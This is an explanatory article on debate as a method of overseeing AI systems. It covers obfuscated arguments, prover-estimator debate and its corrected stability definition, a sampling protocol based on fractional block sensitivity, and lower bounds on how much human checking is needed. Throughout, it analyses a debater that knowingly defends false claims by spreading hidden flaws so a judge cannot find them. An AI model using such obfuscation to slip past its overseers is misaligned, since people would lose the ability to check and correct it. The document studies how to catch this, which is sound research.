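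Another reader proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments before the debate, so that each can quote unsupported passages from the other's. According to the reply, this works and is close to how debate would probably run in practice. But like the doubly-efficient protocols, the proposal covers only arguments short enough for the debaters to write down.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a way for Bob to test whether Alice can answer the questions she claims to have answered. In the factoring example, he multiplies two primes of his own and asks a fresh copy of Alice which intervals contain a factor of the product. Because he chose the primes, he can catch the copy if it claims that no interval contains a factor. The post calls this a trapdoor question. It has to look like the questions in the real debate, or the copy could recognise the test and answer differently.

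A reader pointed out that the copy could also say "I don't know". That would count against Alice only if Bob's question were about as hard as hers, and the researchers didn't know how to express this condition in a useful form, according to the reply. For some problems, Bob can't make a trapdoor question. Suppose the task is to find an input that makes a cryptographic hash function produce a particular output. Bob can pick an input and compute its output, but he has no feasible way to make that output match the required one.

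Obfuscation may also be harder in most subjects than it is in factoring. A commenter on the same post observed that an obfuscated argument has to spread a small chance of error over many different steps. This is easy with possible factors, but in other subjects a lie might soon lead to a contradiction. In reply, one of the researchers suggested that weaker forms of obfuscation are common in tasks such as finding the best option, where Alice may know that more work would improve her answer. In those tasks, Bob can usually win by using more computing power to find a better option. Factoring is different because Bob either finds a factor or gets nothing useful from his search. Nobody had yet shown that such all-or-nothing problems always have some extra structure that an honest debater can use.

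### What limited debaters can verify

The theorems for debaters with unlimited computing power had encouraged researchers to hope that a real AI system could use its efficient way of thinking about a problem to find the right part of an argument too large to write out. Barnes and Christiano concluded that this hope was "overly optimistic". They argued that if the honest debater's computation is limited, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater has enough computing power to verify.

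Debaters limited to polynomial time can establish only conclusions in the complexity class MA. MA extends NP by letting the proof checker make random choices and have a small chance of error, and it lies within PSPACE. A judge who can trust only these conclusions therefore loses most of what the PSPACE and NEXP results seemed to offer.

Debate can still be useful, because an argument can be far too long for a person to check and still short enough for an AI system. But the rules for narrowing a dispute no longer extend what the debaters can verify. Barnes and Christiano note that, with enough computing power to check every step, both debaters could write out their arguments in full. An AI model trained to imitate a human judge could then look for mistakes. Narrowing the dispute to one step would still save the person's time.

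The restriction matters most when an AI system's knowledge comes from concepts that people don't share. Barnes and Christiano think human experts can justifiably be 90% confident about many more questions than they can settle with an argument a layperson could check step by step. The same may be true of an AI system that relies on learned rules of thumb. If the argument in human terms is structured differently from the system's own reasoning, knowing the answer may not help the system find a mistake in that argument. Even if the system could find mistakes reliably, it might be unable to convince the judge that it can.

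Barnes and Christiano expected the problem to also affect iterated amplification, in which an AI system learns to answer hard questions by splitting them into subquestions and combining the answers. The system may be unable to answer some subquestions, and a person may be unable to tell a good split from a bad one without examining the whole tree of subquestions.

They thought researchers could either identify a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably find flaws, or find reasons to trust what a model has learned from data without checking each answer through debate. Prover-estimator debate takes the first approach. Bob estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, so he no longer has to find the false one.

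## Prover-estimator debate

An obfuscated argument can be as ordinary as a pull request that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) points out that such code is probably full of bugs, but neither the reviewer nor the person who wrote it is likely to know where they are.

In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true. Alice then picks one of his probabilities and has to show that it is wrong. If neither of them knows where the flaw is, Bob can spread his doubt over all the subclaims, and Alice knows too little to take advantage of this.

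The protocol first appeared in a June 2025 preprint, whose main theorem contained an error. The error came from the preprint's definition of a stable argument, which is one whose conclusion doesn't change when its parts contain small errors. The researchers corrected the definition and the theorem in a revised paper in July 2026. Posts and comments from 2025 use the old definition, so their examples of stable arguments no longer apply.

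### The rules of a round

Alice first answers the question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. Then come d rounds of splitting. In each round:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She splits the claim into q subclaims. The aggregator, a rule that everyone agreed on beforehand, turns the answers to the subclaims into an answer to the claim.
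3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim in turn. It can depend on the answers to the earlier subclaims, so his probabilities cover every combination of answers.
4. A trusted source of randomness draws one combination of answers from Bob's probabilities. The aggregator turns it into an outcome of 1 (yes) or 0 (no).
5. Alice gains or loses in proportion to the gap between this outcome and the probability Bob gave the claim earlier. She gains if the gap is in the direction she predicted, and loses if it is in the other direction.
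6. Alice picks one subclaim. It becomes the claim for the next round, and Bob is held to the overall probability he gave it.

After the last split, a person answers the one question that remains, and this answer replaces the random outcome.

If Bob's earlier probability was p and there are k rounds still to play after this one, counting the human's answer, Alice's reward is

s × (outcome − p) / ρ^k,

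where s is 1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". Bob's reward is the negative of hers. The stakes therefore grow by a factor of ρ (rho) in each round and reach their full size when the person answers. Alice also receives a small initial reward, which averages 1/ρ^(d+1) times the probability that Bob gave to her answer.

Until the last question, the rules check only whether Bob's probabilities are consistent with each other. If he gave a claim a 20% chance of being true and then gives its subclaims probabilities that imply it is certain, Alice's reward is the difference. If he stays consistent, an error in his probability for the claim must carry over to at least one subclaim, and Alice can continue the debate there.

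### The corrected definition of stability

How quickly Bob can hide an error depends on the aggregator. Let z* be the correct answers to the subclaims and M the aggregator. Now suppose that random errors change some of the answers to give z, and that each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The errors may be correlated in any way. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε and every such pattern of errors,

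P(M(z) ≠ M(z*)) ≤ ρ × ε.

When ρ is 3, errors of one percentage point in the subclaims can change the verdict on the claim at most 3% of the time.

Suppose a claim holds only if ten subclaims are all true, and all ten are true. If Bob says that exactly one is false and each is equally likely to be the false one, he is only ten percentage points off on each subclaim but completely wrong about the claim. So ρ is 10, and in general an AND of q true subclaims has a ρ of q. A claim that rests on a clear majority of many pieces of evidence can have a much smaller ρ. Scientists check for this kind of robustness when they repeat a meta-analysis, leaving out a different study each time, to see whether the result depends on any single study.

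The revised paper moves the preprint's limit from conditional probabilities, which take the answers to earlier subclaims as given, to marginal probabilities, which are the overall chances for each subclaim.

For example, suppose that all ten subclaims are true, and Bob gives a 99% chance that all ten are true and a 1% chance that all are false. His marginal probability for each subclaim is off by one percentage point. But if the first answer drawn is "false", he gives the second subclaim no chance of being true, so that conditional probability is off by 100 points. Under the old definition, this didn't count as a small error, and stability didn't limit the harm it could cause. But Alice gains little from the 100-point error, because the first answer is "false" in only 1% of draws.

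Under the corrected definition, it counts as an error of one point that changes the verdict 1% of the time. The definition also makes ρ at least 1 for any argument whose verdict depends on its subclaims, since all the errors can happen together. At best, then, errors don't grow as they pass from the subclaims to the claim. The preprint had used values of ρ below 1, which would mean that they shrink.

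### Why honesty pays for Alice

Suppose Alice correctly claims that a function computes the right total for an order. She splits this into two subclaims, that it adds up the prices correctly and that it applies the discount correctly. In a second and final round, she splits each of those in two. A claim is true if both of its parts are, so ρ is 2. The stakes are 1/8 for the initial reward, then 1/4, 1/2 and 1.

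Everything Alice says is true, but Bob gives the top claim only a 20% chance. This reduces her expected initial reward from 0.125 to 0.025. Alice says his estimate is too low, and Bob has to decide what to say about the two parts.

If he now admits that both parts are true, he contradicts himself by 80 percentage points, at stakes of 1/4. To stay consistent, he has to give an 80% chance that at least one part contains an error. His best option is to split this evenly, with a 40% chance that the only error is in the first part and a 40% chance that it is in the second. He is then off by 40 points on each part, and Alice picks either one. In the next round he can halve the error again, but the stakes double.

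| When Bob starts telling the truth | Initial reward | First split | Second split | Human's answer | Alice's expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| At the first split | 0.025 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 |
| At the second split | 0.025 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.225 |
| Never | 0.025 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.225 |

Bob's lie reduces his loss by 0.1 at the start and increases it by 0.2 later, no matter when he gives up the lie. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round to ensure this. Bob can shrink his error by at most that factor in each round, so delaying the truth never makes the later increase smaller. In general, an error of e in his first estimate reduces his loss by e/ρ^(d+1) at first and increases it by at least e/ρ^d later.

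The completeness theorem follows. If Alice has a stable argument and answers honestly throughout, her expected payoff is at least

1/ρ^(d+1),

whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has.

The theorem's second condition, provability, requires that Alice be able to answer every subclaim in her own decomposition tree. Otherwise she couldn't tell which of Bob's estimates was furthest from the truth. In the comments on the 2025 post, Irving explained that stability would be too easy to achieve without this condition, because Alice could rewrite the problem in an algebraic form that always supplies plenty of independent evidence but leaves her no way to work out the answers.

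### One flaw among ten subclaims

Now suppose Alice knowingly claims that a false statement is true. She splits it into ten subclaims, all of which must hold for the statement to be true. Exactly one is false, and neither debater has any idea which.

Bob gives the claim a 0% chance of being true, so Alice gets no initial reward. He then says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each has a 1 in 10 chance of being the false one. Every combination of answers drawn from these probabilities contains one "false", so the outcome is always 0. This matches the 0% he gave the claim, so Alice gains nothing from the comparison.

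She has to pick a subclaim. Nine times out of ten it is true, and Bob's estimate of 90% is too low by 10 points. If she says "too low", her average gain, as a fraction of the stakes, is

9/10 × 1/10 − 1/10 × 9/10 = 0.

The first term comes from the nine cases in which she gains a little, and the second from the one case in which she picks the false subclaim and loses a lot. If she says "too high" instead, the signs reverse and the total is still zero. With q subclaims, Bob gives each a 1/q chance of being flawed, and she still breaks even.

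If Alice hides the flaw the same way for six rounds, the argument ends in a million steps. Bob gives the step the debate reaches a one in a million chance of being false. When he had to find the flaw by choosing a subclaim in each round, such an argument left him with a one in a million chance of winning. In prover-estimator debate, he loses a millionth of the final stake in almost every debate and wins nearly all of it in the rare debate that reaches the flaw.

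Bob has to track how the subclaims are related. If he gave each of the ten a 90% chance of being true and treated them as independent, the chance that all ten are true would be about 35%. That would contradict the 0% he gave the claim, and Alice could exploit the difference.

### Estimates that pass for the truth

Obfuscated arguments are rarely this symmetrical. Alice may suspect where the flaw is, or may have built the argument so that some subclaims look safer than others. The soundness proof uses indistinguishability to cover every strategy.

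The correct answer to a subclaim is yes or no. For example, a range of numbers either contains a factor of RSA-2048 or doesn't. But if nobody can tell the ranges apart with the computing power available, Bob can do as well by assigning a probability of 1/q to each of the q ranges as he would by giving the correct answers.

The formal definition uses tests, which are functions that take the question and its subclaims, a set of answers to them, and Bob's stated probabilities, and return a number between −1 and 1. We run each test with the correct answers and again with answers drawn from Bob's probabilities, and average each result over the whole distribution of questions. Bob's estimates are indistinguishable from the truth if, for every test in some class, the two averages differ by less than a small number δ. This is close to outcome indistinguishability, which Cynthia Dwork and others introduced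 in 2021.

The class of tests has to include anything Alice could use against Bob. Her reward in a round depends on the question, the answers, Bob's probabilities and her own choices, so a small program that consults her strategy can calculate the reward and use it as a test. If Alice could expect to gain much from Bob's mistakes, this test would distinguish his estimates from the truth. If his estimates pass every test in the class, her average gain from each round is below 2δ.

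It remains to show that Bob can produce such estimates without enormous computing power. The proof builds them by online gradient descent, a standard method for improving a guess through a series of small corrections:

1. Start with any probabilities for the possible combinations of answers.
2. Look for a test whose average result still differs by at least δ between Bob's estimates and the truth.
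3. If there is one, shift probability towards the combinations that the test shows to be underrated, and adjust the numbers so that none is negative and they add up to 1.
4. Repeat until no test can find a difference of δ.

A known theorem about online gradient descent limits the number of corrections. With q subclaims, there are 2^q combinations of answers, and after T corrections the average difference that the tests found is at most about 3 × √(2^q / T). The procedure continues only while the difference is at least δ, so it must stop within about 9 × 2^q / δ² corrections. For three subclaims and a δ of 0.01, the limit is about 720,000 corrections.

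Nobody can run this procedure in practice, because measuring the difference in step 2 requires the correct answers, which may take exponential computing power to find. But the finished Bob doesn't need those answers, because he only applies the list of corrections, which the theorem shows is fairly short. The proof therefore shows that a good Bob exists but gives no practical way to find him, so that would be left to training.

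Bob's ability to match Alice also depends on what he knows. A commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that in the theory, both debaters have the same set of heuristics, as if they were the same or similar models. He thought Alice shouldn't be able to hide things from a similar model that can see her reasoning or context. The guarantee no longer holds if she is much stronger than Bob or very different from him.

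Prover-estimator debate changes one of the five premises behind a verdict on one step, the one about finding the flaw. An honest Bob no longer has to know where the flaw is, but he must be about as good as Alice at judging where it might be.

### The size of Bob's circuit

The soundness theorem covers every strategy that Alice could use. For each one, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average payoff below

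P(her answer is correct) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is any small positive number. The first part is what she earns by being right, and η is the most she can gain by exploiting Bob. A circuit of size

O(q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²)

can carry out Bob's strategy, where n is the length of the question in bits. Each gate may run Alice's strategy once, so this measures Bob's effort relative to hers. If Alice is expensive to run, so is Bob.

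The number of subclaims, q, must stay constant as questions get longer because of the factor of 2^(3q). Bob needs a probability for every combination of answers, as the example with ten independent subclaims shows, and the number of combinations doubles with each extra subclaim. The factor is 512 with three subclaims, about a billion with ten, and about a billion billion with 20. Alice therefore can't list a hundred pieces of evidence side by side. She has to arrange them in a deeper tree with a few branches at each level, and every extra level divides her guaranteed payoff by ρ.

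The parameter η has to be well below 1/ρ^(d+1), or a liar could earn as much as an honest Alice. Since the size of the circuit grows as 1/η², it also grows at least as fast as ρ^(2d). A full search of the tree would visit q^d steps, so for deep trees the proved bound improves on a full search only if ρ² is less than q. If an argument splits into ten parts at each level, ρ would have to be about 3 or less. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the circuit's size, so a better strategy for Bob might need a smaller circuit.

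### Averages, and who moves first

The guarantee holds on average over questions because indistinguishability is also defined as an average over questions. Bob's estimates can be badly wrong on a particular question, as long as no test can find a pattern in his mistakes across the whole distribution. In the example with ten subclaims, a lying Alice comes out ahead in nine debates out of ten, so her score in a single debate is weak evidence of whether she told the truth. Only her average score is good evidence, so the guarantee suits training better than checking a single answer, which calls for the later protocol by Li and colleagues.

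Bob's strategy in the soundness theorem also depends on Alice's. If she changes how she lies, he may need new estimates. The researchers therefore describe the outcome as a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader (here Alice) commits to a strategy and a follower (Bob) then chooses the best response. Alice knows Bob will do this, so she picks the strategy that will do best once he has responded.

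Suppose Alice commits to a strategy that gives wrong answers to a tenth of the questions. Once Bob has responded, she can expect at most 90% of 1/ρ^(d+1), plus η. If she has stable arguments for the correct answers, she would earn the full 1/ρ^(d+1) by committing to honesty, so honesty is better when η is small enough. The revised paper proves that in every equilibrium of this kind Alice answers all but a small share of questions correctly, provided that she can give stable arguments for almost all questions.

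This is weaker than having a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the opponent does. The doubly-efficient protocols for judgements with one fixed answer give Bob such a strategy, but in prover-estimator debate his best strategy depends on Alice's, so he has to adapt to her. The researchers suggest training Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always trains against an opponent who has already adapted to her.

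So far this has not worked in practice. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models on questions about long passages of text, updating Bob in every iteration and Alice in every fifth. Bob's estimates did not improve reliably. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, they stayed near 50% even though he could see the passage. Alice's strategy barely changed, and her subclaims were often barely related to the claim they were supposed to support.

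Guan and Hou do not think this refutes the theory, but they call the failure structural and not just a result of scale. Their evidence that it is structural is thin, because the models had between one and eight billion parameters, the trees were shallow, and none of the tests involved deliberately hidden flaws. The experiment does show that training can fail to reach an equilibrium that exists in theory.

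### When a true argument is fragile

The completeness theorem assumes stability, so an honest Alice needs a stable argument to be sure of her reward. The soundness theorem doesn't need this assumption, because Bob has a good response to a lying Alice however fragile her argument is.

Suppose ρ is 2, and Alice's only argument for a true claim is an AND of ten subclaims, each of which is an AND of ten steps. All 100 steps at the bottom are true. Bob says the claim is certainly false because of a single flaw somewhere among the 100 steps. He gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and each step a 99% chance. These numbers are perfectly consistent, so Alice earns nothing until a person confirms that the last step is true, which earns her 0.01. If Bob had been honest, she would have received 0.125.

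In this case Bob is rewarded for lying, and Alice gets hardly more reward for a true claim than for a false one. The judge may therefore fail to recognise a correct answer, but the rules still don't reward Alice for a wrong one. Brown-Cohen and Irving write that the stability assumption is needed "for usefulness, but not for safety". This safety covers only incentives, and it depends on Bob finding the good response that the theorem guarantees. When a question has no stable argument, Alice also has little incentive to prefer the right answer.

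Developers can get some warning of this from Alice's average payoff. The average should be at least 1/ρ^(d+1) if she has stable arguments and answers honestly. If it settles well below that, either she is giving wrong answers or her arguments are too fragile. A high average is harder to interpret, because Alice could also be winning against a badly trained Bob.

### Does this solve obfuscation?

Soon after the protocol's release, Beth Barnes, who with Christiano had reported the obfuscation problem in 2020, said she was "really impressed by the technical work". She considered it a big accomplishment to formalize the problem in a way that allowed meaningful proofs. But she didn't think the result should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for oversight methods that break questions into parts. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading because it implied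 that the protocol avoids obfuscation.

Her reason was that the difficulty had always been about completeness. She and Christiano had wanted a way to accept long, honest arguments like the ones for the physics puzzles, and she didn't think the new protocol could handle those examples. Jacob Pfau, who joined the discussion, suggested that the result should still be news to many people who had worried about obfuscation, because it confined the problem to completeness.

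Barnes saw two kinds of hope, one of which is that obfuscation rarely comes up in practice. Her recipe for building obfuscated arguments might fail under fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organised. Or debaters might usually have a compact, stable argument for what they know, and the people in the physics experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Barnes thought there were clear, though possibly rare, counterexamples to the idea that debaters usually have such an argument. In one case she mentioned from Christiano, an AI system learns to translate a language without seeing any translations. It might know what a sentence means but have no argument that a person could follow.

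The other hope is a protocol that lets a judge determine whether the debaters would know where to look if an argument had a flaw. They would know this for the proof behind a primality test, but not for the search for a factor of RSA-2048. A judge who could recognise this difference could trust some arguments that are both long and fragile. Prover-estimator debate doesn't try to draw this distinction. An honest argument in which every step matters has a high ρ, even if the debaters could find any flaw in it immediately.

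Barnes was responding to the 2025 definition of stability, which she read as excluding every argument in which errors can accumulate. The correction allows an argument with a high ρ as long as the stakes grow to match, but the argument's guaranteed payoff is then very small. For an AND of ten subclaims at each of six levels, 1/ρ^(d+1) is one ten-millionth, so Barnes's objection still applies to long arguments of this kind.

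Irving agreed with her comment, and the 2025 post had already stated that the paper "does not resolve whether most questions have stable arguments in practice". Brown-Cohen and Irving described the protocol as a first step. They left open the theoretical question of whether stable arguments exist when there aren't many independent pieces of evidence. They also left open the practical questions of when debaters can find such evidence and whether a judge can tell that it is independent.

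Pfau proposed studying the practical question with debates about a textbook's proof of theorem X. The debaters can see the proof but the judge can't, and the debaters argue about whether it uses theorem Y. A dishonest debater can describe a different valid proof, so checking the logic doesn't settle the dispute. The honest debater has to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally choose, and Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence for that would look like.

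## How sensitive an argument can be before debate stops helping

An honest Alice gets a lower reward in prover-estimator debate as ρ grows. Complexity theorists had already studied ρ under the name fractional block sensitivity. In October 2026, Li and colleagues, four of the six researchers behind the corrected version of prover-estimator debate, used this connection to design a simpler protocol with stronger guarantees. They also proved that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do much better.

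### Measuring how easily errors flip a verdict

Suppose Alice splits a claim into q subclaims and answers each one. A set of subclaims is a sensitive block if changing her answers to exactly those subclaims changes the verdict on the claim.

For example, Alice says that a drug works because the original trial was sound and at least two of its three replications succeeded. She answers "true" to all four subclaims. The subclaim about the original trial is a sensitive block by itself, because changing her answer to it overturns the verdict. Any two of the replication subclaims also form a sensitive block, but a single one doesn't.

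Fractional block sensitivity measures how many sensitive blocks we can fit side by side. We give each sensitive block B a weight w_B of zero or more, and the blocks that contain any one subclaim may have a total weight of at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total we can reach:

ρ = max Σ w_B, where the blocks containing subclaim i have Σ w_B ≤ 1, for every i.

In the drug example, the original trial gets a weight of 1 and each of the three pairs of replications gets 1/2. Each replication belongs to two pairs, whose weights add up to 1. The four weights total 2.5.

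This maximisation is a linear program, and every linear program has a dual, which here is a minimisation with the same answer. The dual puts a weight t_i of zero or more on each subclaim instead of each block:

ρ = min Σ t_i, where the subclaims in B have Σ t_i ≥ 1, for every sensitive block B.

Weights of 1 on the original trial and 1/2 on each replication satisfy the condition and again total 2.5. The maximum can never exceed the minimum, so finding 2.5 both ways proves it is the right value. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the first program as a fractional packing of the blocks and the second as a fractional hitting set.

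The dual weights can also be used for spot-checking. In *Quantum Certificate Complexity*, Aaronson studied a verifier who knows what an input is supposed to be, looks up some of its bits at random, and rejects it if any disagree. Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan (2013) point out in *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* that if the verifier looks up bit i with probability t_i, the expected number of lookups is ρ. Whenever the errors change the outcome, this verifier has at least a 63% chance of finding one.

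Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the block weights as probabilities to show that this quantity equals the ρ of a stable argument. If Bob's errors fall on block B with probability ε × w_B, no subclaim has more than an ε chance of being wrong, and the verdict flips with probability ε × ρ.

### Majorities and conjunctions

Li and colleagues give the example of an AI system that carries out a social science project and claims that one of its statistical assumptions is justified. The judge accepts the claim if a majority of the published papers on the topic are correct and support the assumption. Suppose there are 99 papers, so a majority is 50, and each subclaim concerns one paper.

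If Alice says that 66 papers support the assumption, at least 17 of those 66 answers must be wrong for the verdict to be wrong. We can therefore put a weight of 1/17 on each of the 66, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. The maximisation gives the same total when we spread weight evenly over every group of 17. Li and colleagues round the proportions to two thirds and one sixth, which makes ρ exactly 4.

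If she says only 50 papers support it, a single wrong answer overturns the majority, so each of the 50 papers needs a weight of 1, and ρ is 50.

As in prover-estimator debate, an AND of q true subclaims has a ρ of q. But ρ depends on which side Alice takes. If she says the claim fails because some subclaims are false, the verdict changes only if all her "false" answers change. A weight of 1 on any one of those subclaims is enough, so ρ is 1.

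| Alice's answers | Smallest set of errors that changes the verdict | ρ | Bob's chance of picking an error, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers in favour | any 17 of the 66 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 50 of 99 papers in favour | any one of the 50 | 50 | 2% |
| AND of 99 subclaims, all true | any one of the 99 | 99 | 1% |
| AND of 99 subclaims, some false | all those she called false | 1 | 100% |

Checking the claim that a contract contains a mistake takes much less work than checking the claim that it contains none. If Alice claims there is a mistake, she points to it and Bob checks that passage. For the claim that there are no mistakes, ρ equals the number of passages.

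### Sampling by weight

Before the debate, everyone agrees on an aggregator, a limit ρ and a depth d. Alice then answers the question, and each of the d rounds works as follows:

1. Alice splits the current claim into q subclaims and answers all of them. If the aggregator turns her answers into anything other than the verdict she is defending, she loses.
2. Bob calculates the fractional block sensitivity at her answers. If it is above ρ, she loses.
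3. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random, choosing subclaim i with probability t_i divided by the sum of all the weights. Alice has to defend her answer to it in the next round.

After the last round, a person answers the one question that remains. Alice wins if her answer matches.

In the drug example, Bob picks the original trial 40% of the time and each replication 20% of the time. He therefore has a 40% chance of picking a faulty subclaim whether the original trial was unsound or two of the replications failed. If he picked all four subclaims equally often, he would find an unsound trial only 25% of the time.

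Bob can show that an argument is too sensitive by listing sensitive blocks whose weights add up to more than ρ. He never needs more than q blocks, and the judge can run the aggregator to confirm that each one changes the verdict. If the claim is that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, he would list each of those 50 papers as a separate block.

Bob needs to know only Alice's answers and the aggregator, not which of her answers are wrong or whether any are. He can therefore defeat an obfuscated argument without finding the flaw, as long as the flaw had to be large enough for random checks to hit it.

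### Why Bob catches a lie

Suppose Alice is defending a wrong verdict and has passed the first two checks in the current round. Let B be the set of subclaims she answered wrongly.

1. B cannot be empty. If all her answers were right, the aggregator would return the right verdict, but it returned hers.
2. B is a sensitive block, because correcting exactly those answers changes the verdict to the right one.
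3. The dual weights of the subclaims in B therefore add up to at least 1, while all the weights together add up to at most ρ. Bob picks a subclaim in B with probability at least 1/ρ.
4. If he does, Alice is again defending a wrong answer, and the same reasoning applies to the next round.

Failing a check makes her lose at once, which only helps Bob. After d rounds, the chance that she has lost or is left with a wrong answer to the person's question is at least

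(1/ρ) × (1/ρ) × … × (1/ρ) = ρ^(−d).

Suppose each claim in the literature example rests on 99 smaller ones, to a depth of three, and ρ is 4 throughout. The full tree ends in 99³ = 970,299 questions. On average, Bob catches a false claim in at least one of every 4³ = 64 debates, so 293 debates, each needing one human answer, give him a 99% chance of catching it. One loss by Alice is enough to reject the claim, because an honest Alice with a suitable argument never loses if the person answers correctly.

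Her argument is suitable only if its fractional block sensitivity is at most ρ in every split and she can answer every subclaim herself. In the example, she answers 297 subclaims per debate. Developers can allow more fragile arguments by raising ρ, but they must then repeat the debate more times. With three levels, raising ρ from 4 to 10 reduces Bob's guaranteed chance per debate from 1 in 64 to 1 in 1,000.

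### What changes from prover-estimator debate

The new protocol handles the same arguments as prover-estimator debate, but its guarantee holds for each question separately. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote that they believed an average over questions was necessary, but three months later four of them had this protocol, which doesn't need one. A company can therefore check a single pull request by repeating the debate on it, and can trust the result if the argument is stable enough and the person's answers are right.

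Honesty also becomes a dominant strategy for both sides. Given enough repetitions, an honest Alice beats every Bob, and an honest Bob almost certainly beats every lying Alice. He follows the same rule whatever she does, so he doesn't need retraining whenever she finds a new way to lie. Guan and Hou's models struggled to learn good probability estimates, but here Bob has no estimates to learn. The result is purely theoretical, though, and Alice still has to learn to split claims well.

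The saving is also larger. The new protocol takes about ρ^d debates, times a factor that depends on how certain the judge wants to be. With ten subclaims per level, it therefore beats a full search of a deep tree whenever ρ is below ten. Under the earlier bound, ρ had to be about 3 or less.

Alice can also present more evidence side by side. Under the earlier theorem, Bob had to keep track of every combination of answers, which rules out lists of 99 papers. Now he has to solve the dual program, which can have as many as 2^q − 1 conditions. The theorem doesn't include the time he spends on this, but for a majority vote he can get the weights from the symmetry of the problem.

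True but fragile arguments do no better than before. If an honest Alice's only argument is a long AND, it will exceed the limit and she will lose in the first round.

### Why no checker can do much better

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound. If every split has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ at the correct answers, any method of checking the tree needs a number of human judgements that grows in proportion to ρ^d.

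Suppose a checker asks at most m of the questions at the bottom of the tree, and let R be the tree's fractional block sensitivity. A sensitive block is a set of bottom-level answers that, if changed together, change the verdict at the top. If we draw a sensitive block at random, in proportion to the weights in the maximisation that defines R, it contains any given question with probability at most 1/R. So, on average, at most m/R of the checker's questions fall inside the block. This means there is at least one block from which the checker asks at least one question with probability at most m/R.

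A second group of people could agree with the first on everything except the questions in that block. The correct verdict would be different for the second group, but the checker would receive the same answers from both groups unless one of its questions was in the block.

The last part of the proof shows that R is at least ρ^d. At the top of the tree, some sensitive block of subclaims contains at most a 1/ρ share of the checker's questions. Within each of those subclaims, some smaller block contains at most a 1/ρ share of the remaining questions, and so on down to the bottom. Li and colleagues note that the composition theory of Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan gives the same bound when the bottom-level answers are independent.

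A checker who wants to reach the right verdict with probability at least 1 − ε for either group therefore needs

m ≥ (1 − 2ε) × ρ^d.

With a ρ of 4, three levels and a 10% chance of error, this comes to 52 questions.

The bound counts Bob and the judge as one checker, so it includes every human answer that Bob predicts himself and doesn't require a person to answer ρ^d questions. With the doubly-efficient protocol, a person needs to answer only one, but Bob's work still grows with the size of the full tree, q^d, as Li and colleagues point out. The bound holds even if the checker can see the whole tree and exchange unlimited messages with Alice.

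Two of the theorem's assumptions leave room for improvement. First, every question at the bottom must be distinct, because if all 99 subclaims in an AND depended on the same question, one answer would settle them all. Second, the proof assumes that people's answers to any set of questions can change while their other answers stay the same. Real judgements are more connected. For example, someone who finds a statistical error in one paper has learned something about other papers by the same team, but the theorem doesn't account for Bob using that information.

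The tree is also fixed. Bob may be able to refute a claim using a method unrelated to Alice's argument, such as running a primality test on RSA-2048 instead of searching her intervals for a factor.

All of this depends on treating human judgement as a black box, which all earlier theory of debate also does. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could see inside it completely, since that would be like reading the code behind a person's judgements. They hope that relaxing the assumption only partly might work, or that Bob could exploit the limits on Alice's computing power, but neither idea has produced a protocol yet.

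### A chain in which every step matters

Strict deduction is about as bad as it gets for this kind of debate. Suppose a conclusion depends on T steps, all of which must be correct. As in bisection, Brown-Cohen and colleagues halve such a transcript until single steps remain. Every split is an AND of two subclaims, so ρ is 2, and the tree has log₂(T) levels. This gives

ρ^d = 2^(log₂ T) = T.

Splitting into ten parts at a time doesn't help. The tree has fewer levels, but ρ rises to 10, and the product of ρ across all levels is still T.

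If a chain of 1,024 steps has one flaw, Bob has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it in each debate. He would need 4,714 debates to find the flaw 99% of the time, while checking every step takes only 1,024 checks. A cleverer method could not do much better, because the lower bound is 820 checks for a 10% chance of error.

The prime-counting dispute also covered 1,024 steps. The judge could settle it with one division only because Bob had done the full computation himself. If Bob cannot locate the flaw in a deductive chain, debate saves the judge no work compared with reading the whole chain.

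Many arguments combine both kinds of reasoning. The proof that Bob catches lies also works if ρ differs between levels, and we then multiply the values across levels. Suppose 66 of 99 papers support a claim, and each paper depends on a 32-step derivation in which every step must be right. Then ρ is about 4 for the count of papers and 32 for each derivation. The product is about 128, with the larger factor coming from the derivations, while the argument has 99 × 32 = 3,168 steps in total.

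Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handling such parts separately. Debaters could be required to give formal proofs in Lean for all mathematical subclaims, which a computer would check, and to debate only the subclaims that need human judgement. In the example, this would bring the product back down to about 4. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call it optimistic to hope that every relevant problem is either precise, like a mathematical proof, or supported by plenty of noisy evidence, like much of science.

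The contract in which every passage has to be right doesn't fit that division, because deciding whether a passage is badly worded takes judgement and can't be done in Lean. Even for mathematics, someone has to judge whether the formal statement means the same as the claim in the debate.

### Proofs with one AI system

If Bob only samples subclaims at random, it is natural to ask whether the judge needs a second AI system at all. *How to Avoid Debate* shows that one can be enough when a computation is robust, meaning that its result survives errors in any small fraction ε of the human answers. In the simplest version:

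1. Alice carries out the computation and publishes a hash that commits her to the full list of questions and answers.
2. She gives a short cryptographic proof that the computation, run with those answers, produces the result she claims.
3. The judge picks a number of entries proportional to 1/ε at random, and Alice reveals them.
4. The judge puts those questions to people and compares the answers.

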